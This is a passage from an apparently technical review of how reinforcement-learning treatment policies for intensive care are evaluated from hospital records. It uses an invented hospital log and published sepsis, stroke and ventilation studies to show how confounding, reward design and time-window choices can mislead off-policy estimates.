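| C: high dose for all | 28.3% | 7.4% | 12.0% |

Mortality under clinicians' care is 12.4%, so A would increase deaths and B and C would each prevent a few. The comparison ranks A first, with the lowest mortality among matched patients and by far the largest gap. It ranks C last, although C is exactly as good as B.

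The second premise is the false one. Of the patients who matched A, 95% were mildly ill, while two thirds of the unmatched were severely ill. Among severe patients alone, 50% of those who matched A died, compared with 40% of those who didn't. A policy does well in this comparison if it recommends what clinicians give to low-risk patients, whatever effect the treatment has.

Agreement also depends on the patient in real records. In the Korean stroke registry, Rhee found that a history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, was the characteristic that most distinguished the patients on whom a learned policy and physicians disagreed. In their tube-feeding study, Tan and colleagues also found the lowest mortality where the policy and clinicians agreed. They interpret this partly as a sign that the policy follows clinicians in low-risk patients and departs from them in high-risk ones,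 which implies that the second premise is false.

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* shows how much the result can depend on the policy's usual dose. Its two learned policies differed mainly in how much opioid and propofol they prescribed. Patients died less often when their care was closer to the lower-dosing policy, and more often when it was closer to the higher-dosing one. Propofol accounted for much of this. Lower doses of propofol may be safer, or clinicians may give less of it to patients who are doing better, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

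The third premise would remain a problem even if the groups were equally ill, because a benefit seen in one set of patients may not carry over to another. For example, nearly all of policy C's departures from clinicians' decisions are for patients with mild illness, who gain nothing from them.

### U-curves for random treatment and no treatment

In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues tested the U-curve on a learned sepsis policy and two clearly bad policies, one that chose doses at random and one that never gave any fluid or vasopressor. For all three, mortality was lowest where the dose given equalled the dose recommended, and it rose as the gap between the two doses grew. For vasopressors, the results for the three policies were indistinguishable.

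The never-treat policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the gap equals the dose the patient received. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so the graph shows only this correlation and doesn't measure how good the policy is.

The other two curves look similar because the researchers used quartile dose bins, and the typical doses in all but the top bin are close to zero on the scale of the graph. The AI Clinician's non-zero fluid levels, for example, were 1 to 50, 50 to 180, 180 to 530 and over 530 mL per 4 hours, while its graph ran from 1,200 mL below the recommended dose to 1,200 mL above it. A patient who received 1,100 mL would be 1,100 mL above a recommendation of no treatment and about 985 mL above a recommendation in the middle of the 50 to 180 mL level. Unless a policy recommends the top level, the difference between the given and recommended doses is therefore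 close to the dose given, and the U-curve is close to the never-treat curve.

Bins of equal width would reduce this effect, but Gottesman and colleagues point out that nearly all the records would then fall into the first few bins, leaving very few for the sickest patients. They advise against using U-curves at all and recommend asking clinical experts whether a policy makes sense. A developer who still presents a U-curve can at least draw the same curve for random and never-treat policies. If those curves look as good, the U-curve is no evidence for the learned policy.

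### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticized both lines of evidence for the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied within months in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

The critics first pointed to a graph in the original paper, in which a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' care in most of the 500 repetitions. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues rightly attributed this to the artefact that Gottesman and colleagues had found with their never-treat policy, whose estimate covers only the healthiest patients.

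Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician's estimate has the same flaw, because it gives almost no weight to patients whom the policy would have treated very differently. Some very ill patients die whatever their clinicians do, and these deaths count against the clinicians but not against a policy that recommends something else for such patients. Defenders of the estimate reply that a policy favoured by this bias would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

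That reply covers only policies that drop the sickest patients from the estimate by recommending less treatment than clinicians gave. Recommending more can drop them just as well. In the altered log, every severe patient received the high dose, so none matched policy A, and its estimated mortality was 5.0%. A policy that gave the low dose to mild patients and a triple dose to severe ones would get the same estimate, because nobody received a triple dose.

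Komorowski and colleagues have a better defence, which is that they let the policy choose only among treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 patient groups, clinicians gave the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. This limit reduces the problem at each step, but care will seldom match the policy throughout a stay if clinicians choose each recommended treatment only 5% or 10% of the time.

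The critics objected that the U-curves differed between the two databases. In MIMIC-III, patients who received up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended had nearly double the mortality, but in eRI the same shortfall made no difference to mortality. The critics add that a patient who received 800 mL more than the policy advised may have been sicker to begin with.

Komorowski and colleagues answer that they would expect the policy to perform better on patients from the database it came from. They also note that the MIMIC-III test set had only 3,417 patients, against about 80,000 in eRI, so its curves are noisier, and that trials had not settled whether restricting fluid harms people with sepsis. Each point is reasonable, but together they weaken the original claim. If restricting fluid may be harmless, a rise in mortality with every shortfall is more likely to reflect which patients got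 less fluid than harm from the shortfall itself.

They also concede a flaw in the graph. It averages the gap over a patient's stay, so someone who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as having matched the policy. They drew new graphs using the total absolute gap, so that too much and too little no longer cancel, and say that these look different. But the total grows with every step, so patients with longer records tend to have larger totals even if each dose was just as close to the recommendation.

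Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the policy, using 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, 40% of whom died. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to a mortality of about 30%. Yet it recommended no treatment for one patient during a long period of low blood pressure. The reply objects that this was a different model, built on a small and unusually ill group, and that one patient proves little. These objections are fair, and the example is better evidence about the evaluation method than about the AI Clinician, because it shows that a policy with a high estimated value can still leave a patient's low blood pressure untreated.

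The reply reports one new test, in which simulating patients under the clinicians' policy with the AI Clinician's model gave a mortality of 22.47%, compared with the recorded 22.5%. This checks the model against care that clinicians gave, so it doesn't test the model's predictions for the treatments on which the policy and clinicians differ. Komorowski and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready for clinical use and needed prospective testing.

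### Regressing outcomes on disagreement

Some researchers adjust the comparison for how ill the patients were. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used regression to compare policies trained on different rewards, because an off-policy estimate would score each policy by its own reward and make the values hard to compare.

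At each step, they measured the distance between the clinician's treatment and the policy's on the five-by-five grid of dose levels:

d = √[ (difference in fluid level)² + (difference in vasopressor level)² ]

They averaged d over each patient's stay, rescaled it so that one unit is one standard deviation, and fitted

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × average distance + terms for the patient's condition at the start

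The terms covered age, organ failure, other illnesses, lactate, shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) and ventilation. The model for deaths was logistic. A positive β₁ means that, among patients who were similarly ill at the start, those whose care was further from the policy died more often.

Adjusting for severity corrects the direction of the comparison on the hospital log. The next table gives the results of a linear regression of death on mismatch, without and with adjustment for severity. The fourth column multiplies the adjusted coefficient by the share of patients whose care departed from the policy, a natural way to convert it into a number of deaths.

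| Policy | β₁, no adjustment | β₁, adjusted for severity | Implied change in deaths per 1,000 | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +21.0 points | −3.1 points | 7 more | 16 more |
| B | +8.6 points | +3.1 points | 4 fewer | 4 fewer |
| C | −21.0 points | +3.1 points | 23 fewer | 4 fewer |

The adjusted coefficients correctly show that departing from A helps patients and departing from B or C harms them. They don't give the size of the benefit, because the regression assumes that a departure has the same effect on every patient. In the log, departures affect only severe patients, and those from C are mostly among mild ones. The regression's assumption is the third premise, and adjusting for severity doesn't make it true.

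The problem is harder when severity changes during the stay. In the two-day version of the log, all 1,000 patients look alike on admission, so adjusting for their condition at that point changes nothing. On the second day, clinicians give the high dose mainly to patients who have become severely ill, and the comparison of death rates for that day's treatment again favours policy A, 7.4% against 28.3%.

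Adding the second day's severity to the regression would correct that comparison but bias the one for the first day. Patients who start on the low dose are three times as likely to be severely ill the next day. If everyone then received the low dose on the second day, mortality would be 18.5% after a low first dose and 9.5% after a high one. All of this difference arises through the second day's severity, so a regression that holds that severity constant shows no effect of the first dose. Importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation avoid this problem by handling one step at a time, which a single per-patient regression cannot do.

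Tan and colleagues adjusted only for the starting condition, so their analysis has the first of these two problems. They fitted the regression to 25,370 stays in MIMIC-IV and 4,404 in AmsterdamUMCdb, a Dutch database. The table gives β₁ for hospital mortality.

| Policy trained on | MIMIC-IV | AmsterdamUMCdb |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from discharge summaries | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Organ failure, lactate and survival | 0.50 | 0.60 |
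| Survival only | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Early warning score (NEWS2) and survival | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| None (random treatment) | −0.01 | 0.24 |

A coefficient of 0.48 means that the odds of death are about 1.6 times as high for each additional standard deviation of distance from the policy. All four learned policies pass this test in both databases, but random treatment also passes it in the Dutch data. Its coefficient there is 0.24 (interval 0.12 to 0.37), not far below the 0.31 for the policy trained on early warning scores. The paper describes the random policy's associations as weak or inconsistent and takes them as a sign that the other results don't come from differences in treatment in general, but the Dutch figure doesn't support that.

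Even a coefficient near zero for random treatment offers limited reassurance. Averaged over many random recommendations, a patient who receives level 0 or level 4 of a drug is 2 levels away from the recommendation, and one who receives level 2 is 1.2 levels away. Distance from a random policy is large for untreated patients, who tend to do well, and for the most heavily treated, who tend to do badly, so the two groups can cancel out in a single linear term. Other results from MIMIC-IV fit this explanation. Patients further from the random policy spent more days free of organ support and came out of shock about four hours sooner for each standard deviation of distance, as one would expect if most of them were lightly treated.

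Distance from a learned policy is not symmetric in this way. If the policy usually recommends low doses, the patients who received the highest doses will be furthest from it. Tan and colleagues use the same control in their tube-feeding study. After adjustment, patients whose feeding was further from the learned policy died more often, while distance from a random policy was not associated with death. They conclude that their policy has captured something about treatment that matters for outcomes, but add that records alone cannot show cause. A better control would be a deliberately poor policy with the same average doses as the learned one.

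The sepsis study also used the amount of treatment as an outcome. Patients whose treatment was further from the discharge-summary policy received more fluid and vasopressor, which the paper interprets as evidence that the policy gets good results with less treatment. But the distance is calculated from the dose, so for a policy that recommends low doses, the two rise together whether or not the extra treatment was needed.

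### Matching each patient with similar ones

Instead of adjusting one coefficient, Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, look up what happened to similar patients who received the recommended treatment. They used 10,739 periods of ventilation from MIMIC-III. For a patient in state s who is to get treatment a, the predicted next state is a weighted average of the recorded next states of other patients:

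ŝ′ = Σᵢ Kᵢ s′ᵢ / ( Σᵢ Kᵢ + λ )

Kᵢ measures how similar record i is in the patient's current measurements, the ventilator settings, and a severity score z. It falls to zero when a record differs too much in any of them. λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Repeating the prediction every four hours, with settings chosen by the policy, simulates a whole stay, much as Weng and colleagues did with a neural network.

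The method compares similar patients, unlike the crude comparison. On the hospital log, it would predict policy A's results for severe patients from the 40 severe patients who received the low dose, and arrive at the correct 14.0%. Because it moves forward one step at a time, it can also account for changes in a patient's condition, which a regression on starting severity cannot.

The formula still depends on overlap. If no record is similar enough, every Kᵢ is zero and the formula returns zero for every measurement. If the measurements are standardised, as is common, zero is the average, so the formula would predict average measurements four hours later for a patient with no counterpart in the records. Widening the definition of "similar" brings in less comparable patients. In the altered log, a severe patient under policy A could then match only the mild patients who received the low dose,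 and would seem to have a mortality of 5%.

Matching also cannot remove confounding by things that staff didn't record. Lee and colleagues add the score z partly to deal with hidden differences between patients. They call it a propensity score, which usually means the probability of receiving a treatment, but z is a predicted risk of dying within 90 days. It is calculated once at the start from ten recorded measurements, so it adds no information that the records lack. It is also a weak predictor. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 66% of the time.

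The policies were designed to raise blood oxygen without using high oxygen concentrations or large breath volumes, so the study does not estimate deaths. Policies built from neural networks scored higher than simpler decision trees under fitted Q evaluation, but one of them scored especially poorly under weighted importance sampling. Under the matching method, policies trained with penalties for aggressive ventilator settings scored higher.

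The simulated results suggest why. One decision tree gave a high oxygen concentration in 99% of steps, and another tree of the same depth never did. Simulated stays ended with blood oxygen above 95% in 100% of cases under the first tree and 99.7% under the second. Such opposite strategies should probably not give such similar results. Averaging over many similar patients seldom produces extreme values, which may flatten the differences between policies. If blood oxygen hardly varies between policies, the ranking comes mainly from the penalties, which depend on the settings a policy chooses rather than on what happens to the patient.

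## Unrecorded reasons for treatment and rewards that reflect severity

Importance sampling gave the correct estimate for policy A (low dose for all) because the hospital log records severity, the only thing that influenced both the dose and the chance of death. Suppose instead that staff judged severity but did not record it, so the log contains only doses and deaths.

Researchers would then estimate that clinicians give the low dose to 76% of patients, since 760 of the 1,000 received it. Each of the 760 would have the same weight, 1/0.76 or about 1.32, so the estimated mortality under Policy A would be their crude mortality of 7.4% instead of the true 14.0%. Policy A would appear to prevent 50 deaths per 1,000 patients, when it would cause 16 more. An outcome model fitted without severity would produce the same error.

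The usual warning signs do not appear. The average weight is exactly 1, and the effective sample size rises from 529 to 760, so the wrong estimate looks better supported than the right one. More patients would only narrow the 95% interval around the wrong estimate, from about 5.5% to 9.2% with 1,000 patients to 7.2% to 7.6% with 100,000.

### Confounding over a sequence of decisions

Real databases contain many measurements of severity, but not everything that clinicians notice. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that emergency patients may also have no earlier records at the hospital. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the recognition of sepsis, and so the first antibiotics, and it also affects survival.

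The stroke registry that Rhee studied contains a likely example of this problem. Doctors give anticoagulants to stroke patients with atrial fibrillation to prevent further strokes, yet the treated patients had a recurrence rate one percentage point higher than the others, even after a doubly robust adjustment for recorded differences (p = 0.019). Rhee warns against concluding that the drugs cause strokes. The treated patients had arrived with more severe strokes, and the comparison group had only 527 people.

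Severity also changes during a stay in response to treatment, and step-by-step estimators can adjust for these changes only if the records include severity at every step. In the two-day version of the log, policy A's true mortality is 18.5%. Without the second day's severity, importance sampling gives 8.9%, which is the crude mortality of the 345 patients who had the low dose on both days.

An unrecorded factor that influences every decision distorts outcome estimates more the longer the stay. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a toy case in which treatment has no effect. In clinical terms, half the patients are robust and survive, and the other half are frail and die, whether or not they are treated. The records don't show who is robust. Suppose doctors treat robust patients 59% of the time at each step and frail patients 41% of the time. Patients who receive treatment at every step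 are then mostly robust, so weighted importance sampling overestimates survival under a policy of always treating.

| Decisions per patient | Estimated survival, always treat | Estimated survival, never treat | True survival, either policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% | 50% |
| 5 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 13 | 99% | 1% | 50% |

A modest preference at each step almost completely reverses the evidence over a stay of ordinary length, even with an unlimited number of patients.

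### Limits on the influence of hidden factors

Researchers cannot tell from the records how strongly hidden factors influenced treatment. In a sensitivity analysis, they can assume a limit on that influence and calculate every policy value consistent with the limit and the records.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, state the limit in terms of odds. Let μ(a | s) be the probability of treatment a given the recorded state, and μ(a | s, u) the probability given the hidden factor u as well. Their sensitivity model requires

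1/Γ ≤ [ μ(a | s, u) / (1 − μ(a | s, u)) ] ÷ [ μ(a | s) / (1 − μ(a | s)) ] ≤ Γ

With Γ = 1, hidden factors have no influence. With Γ = 2, they can at most double or halve the odds of a treatment. The limit on the odds gives a range for the inverse probability, which is the importance weight of a patient who received the recommended treatment:

1 + (1/Γ)(1/μ(a | s) − 1) ≤ 1/μ(a | s, u) ≤ 1 + Γ(1/μ(a | s) − 1)

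In the log without severity, μ is 0.76 for the low dose. With Γ = 2, each weight can lie between 1.16 and 1.63. The weights must still add up to 1,000, so the survivors share whatever remains after the deaths are weighted. Mortality under policy A is highest, at 9.1%, if the 56 patients who died all have a weight of 1.63. It is lowest, at 6.5%, if they all have a weight of 1.16.

| Γ | Possible chance of low dose for a patient | Lowest mortality under A | Highest mortality under A |
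|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 61% to 86% | 6.5% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 44% to 93% | 6.0% | 12.7% |
| 12.7 | 20% to 98% | 5.7% | 27.8% |

The highest possible mortality under policy A reaches the clinicians' 12.4% when Γ is about 3.8. For smaller values of Γ, policy A appears to save lives even in the worst case. Namkoong and colleagues call this threshold the design sensitivity. In the log, however, clinicians gave the low dose to only 20% of severe patients, which requires a Γ of 12.7. A researcher who considered 3 a generous upper limit for Γ would therefore endorse a harmful policy.

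Thresholds from different papers are not always comparable. Namkoong and colleagues compare two patients with the same records but different hidden factors, rather than one patient with the average. Under their definition, the hidden severity in the log has a Γ of 36, which is the odds of the low dose for mild patients (9) divided by the odds for severe patients (0.25).

The ranges become too wide to use over a long stay. If clinicians rarely give a treatment, the upper limit multiplies its weight by nearly Γ, so a Γ of only 1.2 at each of 13 decisions could make the total weight almost 11 times as large. Both groups of researchers therefore add assumptions about the hidden factors.

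Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden factors affect only one decision. They used a sepsis simulator with at most five steps, in which unrecorded illnesses influenced whether patients got antibiotics on arrival and later treatment depended only on recorded signs. The true Γ was 5. For any assumed Γ up to 5.6, their method showed that giving antibiotics immediately was better than withholding them. A simpler method, which multiplies whole-stay weights by the limit, supported that conclusion only up to 1.75. In a second simulation, of speech treatment for autistic children, the standard estimate favoured the worse of two policies. The sensitivity analysis showed that a Γ of 2 could account for that policy's apparent advantage.

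The assumption that unrecorded reasons affect only one decision is plausible for antibiotics given on arrival, but harder to defend for fluids and vasopressors, which clinicians adjust for days while watching the patient. The method also depends on importance weights, and Namkoong and colleagues found that overlap became a problem beyond ten steps.

Kallus and Zhou allow for hidden factors at every step but assume that past treatment doesn't change them. Socioeconomic status would fit this assumption, but how ill a patient looks would not, because treatment is supposed to change it. Their method estimates the long-run average reward of a process that never ends, so it doesn't directly fit an intensive care stay. They tested it only on a small random walk and a nine-square grid. They recommend using sensitivity analysis to guide further data collection or a trial, not to replace a trial.

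Choosing Γ is the weakest step. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who make the decisions. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which deals with single decisions, also leaves the choice to prior beliefs, but proposes checking it against bounds from another source, such as randomised eligibility for a programme. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a sepsis application on MIMIC-III that used values of Γ between 1.4 and 2.5. Allowing for confounding moved its policy from fluids towards vasopressors. On the hospital log, setting Γ to 2.5 gives an upper bound of 10.0% on policy A's mortality, still below the true 14.0%. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when the range is narrow, but that is sound only if Γ is large enough.

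### The E-value

Medical researchers often use a simpler measure, the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017). It is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed association, after adjustment for the measured factors. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

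E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

In the log without severity, 28.3% of high-dose patients and 7.4% of low-dose patients died, a risk ratio of 3.8. The E-value is 7.1. Severity is that strong, although researchers might think no hidden factor could be. Severe patients on the high dose died eight times as often as mild ones, and severe illness was 12.7 times as common among high-dose patients as among low-dose ones. Severity could therefore account for the whole association, and adjusting for it reverses the association.

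A large E-value is reassuring only if researchers know how strong the likely confounders are. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming specific confounders, comparing the E-value with the associations of measured factors, and reporting an E-value for the confidence interval. The E-value is also limited for judging treatment policies because it describes one treatment and one outcome, while a policy's estimated gain is a difference between two averages over many treatments. Researchers have to convert that difference into a risk ratio, and their choice of conversion can determine the resulting E-value.

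### A gain that depended on the reward

Rhee's stroke study shows how a policy can appear better than clinicians even when the records contain a lot of information about severity. Its 44,894 patients came from a registry of 129,033 at 20 Korean hospitals and were admitted after a 2018 change in treatment guidelines. Doctors chose among six combinations of antithrombotic drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge.

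The main outcome was the modified Rankin Scale at three months, which grades disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward was minus one sixth of the score, with 0.3 deducted for death and 0.1 added for a score of 0 or 1. Apart from these adjustments, each additional point on the scale lowers the reward by about 0.167.

Rhee first compared five families of algorithm on a common reward, using an earlier set of patients from the registry. None showed a gain over physicians. The main tests of the reward, on the 44,894 patients, used only conservative Q-learning, so the study doesn't show how the other four would have responded. The study used 14 reward designs in all, six of them central to the argument.

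With the standard reward, FQE, the repeated-regression method, estimated a gain over physicians of +0.0069 (p = 0.048). Rhee then added a penalty for early neurological deterioration (a marked worsening within 72 hours), and the estimated gain rose to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). A developer could have published this as strong evidence of improvement, but the gain equals only 0.06 points on the Rankin scale, and Rhee takes one full point as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

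To remove baseline prognosis from the reward, Rhee next trained a model to predict each patient's three-month score from 743 features that excluded treatment, and replaced the score with the difference between the actual and predicted values. The predictions explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. The correlation between the reward and stroke severity on arrival fell from −0.52 to −0.05. The table shows the estimated gain under each combination of rewards.

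| Deterioration penalty | Rankin score as recorded | Rankin score minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| As recorded | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |
| Minus prediction | not reported | +0.0025 |

The first two rows form a factorial experiment that varies two features of the reward separately. Removing prognosis from the Rankin score lowered the gain by 0.0036 without the penalty and by about 0.0167 with it. The average effect was −0.0101 (p = 0.001), and the difference between the two effects was also significant (p = 0.004). Removing prognosis from the penalty as well gave a final estimated gain of +0.0025 (p = 0.291). Rhee reports that the change to the Rankin score accounts for 218.6% of the fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025. The percentage exceeds 100 because that change alone lowered the gain below zero, and the change to the penalty then raised it to +0.0025.

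The pattern also held for disability at one year. Among 35,744 patients, a gain of 0.0133 became −0.0004 when Rhee removed prognosis from the reward.

Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. Sicker patients get different treatment and have worse outcomes, so a reward based on the outcome partly measures how ill patients were on arrival. The evaluation can then give a policy a higher score for recommending treatments that healthier patients tended to receive.

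If the value model adjusted correctly for baseline severity, subtracting a baseline prediction from the reward would not change the comparison, because both policies start with the same patients and the same amount is subtracted from both values. On the full hospital log, for example, policy A is still 1.6 points worse than the clinicians after subtracting the average mortality of each severity group. The drop in the stroke study therefore suggests that the value model had not adjusted fully for baseline severity. The value model used 421 features, while the baseline prediction used 743. The learned policy also changed with the reward, which could account for part of the drop.

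Researchers can use the log to see both the benefit and the drawback of the adjustment. Suppose the value model cannot use severity, but they can subtract each severity group's average mortality from the outcome.

| Policy | Unadjusted estimate, deaths per 1,000 | Adjusted estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low dose for all | 50 fewer | 4 more | 16 more |
| C: high dose for all | 159 more | 13 fewer | 4 fewer |

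The adjustment corrects the direction of the estimated effect for both policies, but not its size. For policy A, it removes about three quarters of the real harm from the estimate, because the group averages already include the effects of the treatments patients received.

Rhee therefore describes the adjusted reward as a stress test rather than an estimate of a treatment's effect. To measure how much real benefit the adjustment might remove, Rhee added known treatment effects to simulated outcomes and repeated the procedure. The adjustment removed 24% to 26% of the added effects, and a separate calculation put the loss at up to 27%. Correcting for a 27% loss raises the +0.0033 estimate to about +0.0045, which is still small. These calculations assume that treatment helps everyone equally. On the hospital log, where it helps only severe patients, the loss for policy A is much larger.

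Two further analyses did not use reinforcement learning. One fitted separate outcome models for patients with and without statins. The apparent benefit of statins fell by 75% after Rhee removed the effect of prognosis, and by 90% among the 9,900 patients who had a realistic chance of receiving either treatment. A small benefit remained statistically detectable. The other analysis examined repeat ischaemic strokes directly and found no significant reduction in any of three treatment comparisons. Neither analysis evaluated the learned policy, but both make a large hidden gain less likely.

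Rhee also compared FQE estimates with values read directly from the function that the algorithm had fitted during training. Across about 450 training runs, the direct values were between 5 and 131 times as large as the FQE estimates. Rhee suggests that gains of 0.10 to 0.32 reported elsewhere could shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 under FQE, but calls this speculative. The ratios vary too widely to convert direct values into FQE estimates. Such a conversion also would not apply to the AI Clinician, whose developers used importance sampling.

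The E-value in this study is misleading because it depends on the precision of the estimated gain as much as on its size. The calculation converted the gain into a risk ratio by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential. The gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, but treating the 15 model fits as independent, instead of using three random seeds, raises the E-value for the same gain to 302.43. Rhee only partly addresses this problem, and interprets the 18.37 as showing that a result can withstand hidden confounders and still depend on prognosis in the reward.

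A common conversion for continuous outcomes, used for example in *Intervention–analog association between traditional Chinese medicine syndrome load and lipid/C-reactive protein biomarkers*, divides the effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, multiplies by 0.91 and takes the exponential. The three-month Rankin score had a standard deviation of 1.7, so a gain of 0.06 points gives a risk ratio of about 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. On that scale, fairly weak hidden confounding could explain the original result. Rhee calls the conversion non-standard and the values approximate upper bounds, but still counts the result as passing the check for hidden confounders.

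### Checking balance over long treatment sequences

Researchers can also check whether the weights have made differently treated patients comparable. In the hospital log, 5% of low-dose patients and 67% of high-dose patients are severely ill. After each patient is weighted by the inverse probability of the dose received, the figure is 20% in both groups, as in the whole hospital. This agreement is called covariate balance. If the groups are not balanced, either the model of clinicians' choices is wrong or the groups have too few patients.

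Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied the check to the standard sepsis problem, with stays of up to 18 steps. They estimated the clinicians' probabilities with boosted decision trees. At each step they tested whether the weighted averages of measurements such as vital signs agreed between patients who had received different treatment sequences.

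The number of possible treatment sequences grows from 25 after one step to 625 after two and 15,625 after three, nearly as many as the 17,083 admissions from which the AI Clinician learned. Ordinary weights improved balance for only the first three steps in the training data and the first two in the test data. When Spear and colleagues considered only the five fluid levels, the improvement lasted for five steps in the training data and four in the test data. Cutting stays short helped only in some cases.

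Spear and colleagues also checked whether the average imbalance fell below 0.25, a conventional threshold, and it did not. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with unweighted patients, because they divided each difference by its standard error, while the threshold comes from studies that divided by the standard deviation. A difference divided by its standard error averages about 0.8 in absolute value when two large groups differ only by chance.

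Spear and colleagues show that the apparent improvement in balance throughout the stay with clipped weights, or with the self-normalised weights used in weighted importance sampling, is largely an artefact. Late in a stay, the probability of any exact treatment sequence is so small that every patient's weight reaches the cap. All patients then count equally, and the comparison is the same as an unweighted one. Self-normalised weights have a similar effect when only one or two patients share a sequence, because dividing by the sum of the weights removes most of the adjustment.

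Spear and colleagues conclude that either sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the existing checks cannot assess them, and that researchers cannot call the results statistically robust in either case. Their data cannot show which explanation is correct, because having too few patients at later steps would produce the same failure even if the model of clinicians' choices were right.

The claim that the check can detect hidden confounding is too strong, because researchers can check balance only on what the hospital recorded. Suppose the log recorded patients' age but not severity. A correct model of how the dose depends on age would balance age between the two dose groups, but policy A's estimate could still be far too low.

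## How the timing of the records changes the answer

Even if a hospital records every reason for every treatment, researchers can end up with a misleading log if they put the reasons and treatments in the wrong order. Match rates and off-policy estimates both need a table with one row per time step, but staff don't measure and treat patients on that schedule. A nurse may measure blood pressure every few minutes, and a doctor may change a dose three times in an hour and then leave it alone overnight.

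### Cutting a stay into windows

Researchers pick a starting time t₀ and a width Δt, and divide each patient's stay at the times t_k = t₀ + kΔt. Within each window they usually average the vital signs, add up the fluids and take the highest vasopressor rate. This is called binning or resampling. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 resampled their data. Sixteen used only 4-hour windows and 11 used 1-hour windows. Only one of the 50 explicitly modelled the irregular gaps between decisions.

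Grouping records into wide time windows can hide a delay in treatment. Suppose a policy would start a vasopressor for low blood pressure at 08:00, and the clinician starts the same dose at 11:00. If each window keeps only the highest dose, a single 4-hour window from 08:00 to 12:00 counts as a match. With 1-hour windows, the policy and clinician disagree for the first three hours and match only in the last.

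### A blood pressure that already contains the drug's effect

Researchers also have to decide which window's measurements to pair with each window's treatment. In this invented timeline, a doctor starts a vasopressor whenever mean arterial pressure drops below 65 mmHg.

| Time | Hourly pressure readings (mmHg) | Average | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | 74, 72, 72, 70 | 72 | none |
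| 08:00–12:00 | 66, 54, 70, 74 | 66 | started at 09:10 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 74, 74, 76, 76 | 75 | running |

The doctor started the drug because of the reading of 54 at 09:00. If researchers pair the drug with the average from the same window, the log shows the doctor starting a vasopressor at a pressure of 66, because that average includes two readings taken after the drug had begun to work. A policy that follows the doctor's own rule would recommend no drug at 66, so its recommendation counts as a mismatch. If the policy is deterministic, importance sampling then gives this patient's whole stay a weight of zero.

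The damage to estimates of outcome can be worse. Suppose 200 patients arrive in shock with the same low pressure, and staff give a vasopressor to 100 of them, chosen at random. Pressure recovers within the window in 60 of the treated patients and 20 of the untreated ones. With or without the drug, 10% of the patients whose pressure recovers die, as do 50% of the others.

| Pressure over the window | Treated: patients (deaths) | Untreated: patients (deaths) |
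|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 60 (6) | 20 (2) |
| Still low | 40 (20) | 80 (40) |
| All | 100 (26) | 100 (42) |

The drug cuts mortality from 42% to 26%, and because staff chose whom to treat at random, a simple comparison of the two groups gives the right answer. But if the state is the window's average pressure, an estimator compares treated and untreated patients who ended up with the same average pressure, and their mortality is identical. Importance sampling and a fitted outcome model therefore both estimate 34% mortality for always treating and 34% for never treating.

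If the drug also had a side effect that killed three more patients in every 100, it would still save lives, with a mortality of 29%. But the misaligned estimate would be 37%, against 34% for never treating, so it would favour withholding the drug. This error is hard to detect from the importance weights, which still average 1. The effective sample size for always treating is 86, compared with 100 when the state is the pressure on arrival.

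*Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, 2026) examines this kind of misalignment in sepsis research. Frost and colleagues cite it for the recommended remedy of taking the patient's state from the window just before the treatment, and Sun and Tang align their sepsis data this way. A measurement from an earlier window cannot reflect the effect of a drug given later, so using that window would correct the estimate for the 200 patients, provided it shows how ill they were on arrival.

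### When the cause moves to the wrong side of the treatment

The shift creates a different error. The drug started in the 08:00–12:00 window, so its state is now the average blood pressure from 04:00 to 08:00, which is 72, and the next state is 66. In this log, a doctor appears to have given a vasopressor to a patient with normal pressure, and the drop that prompted the treatment looks like its result.

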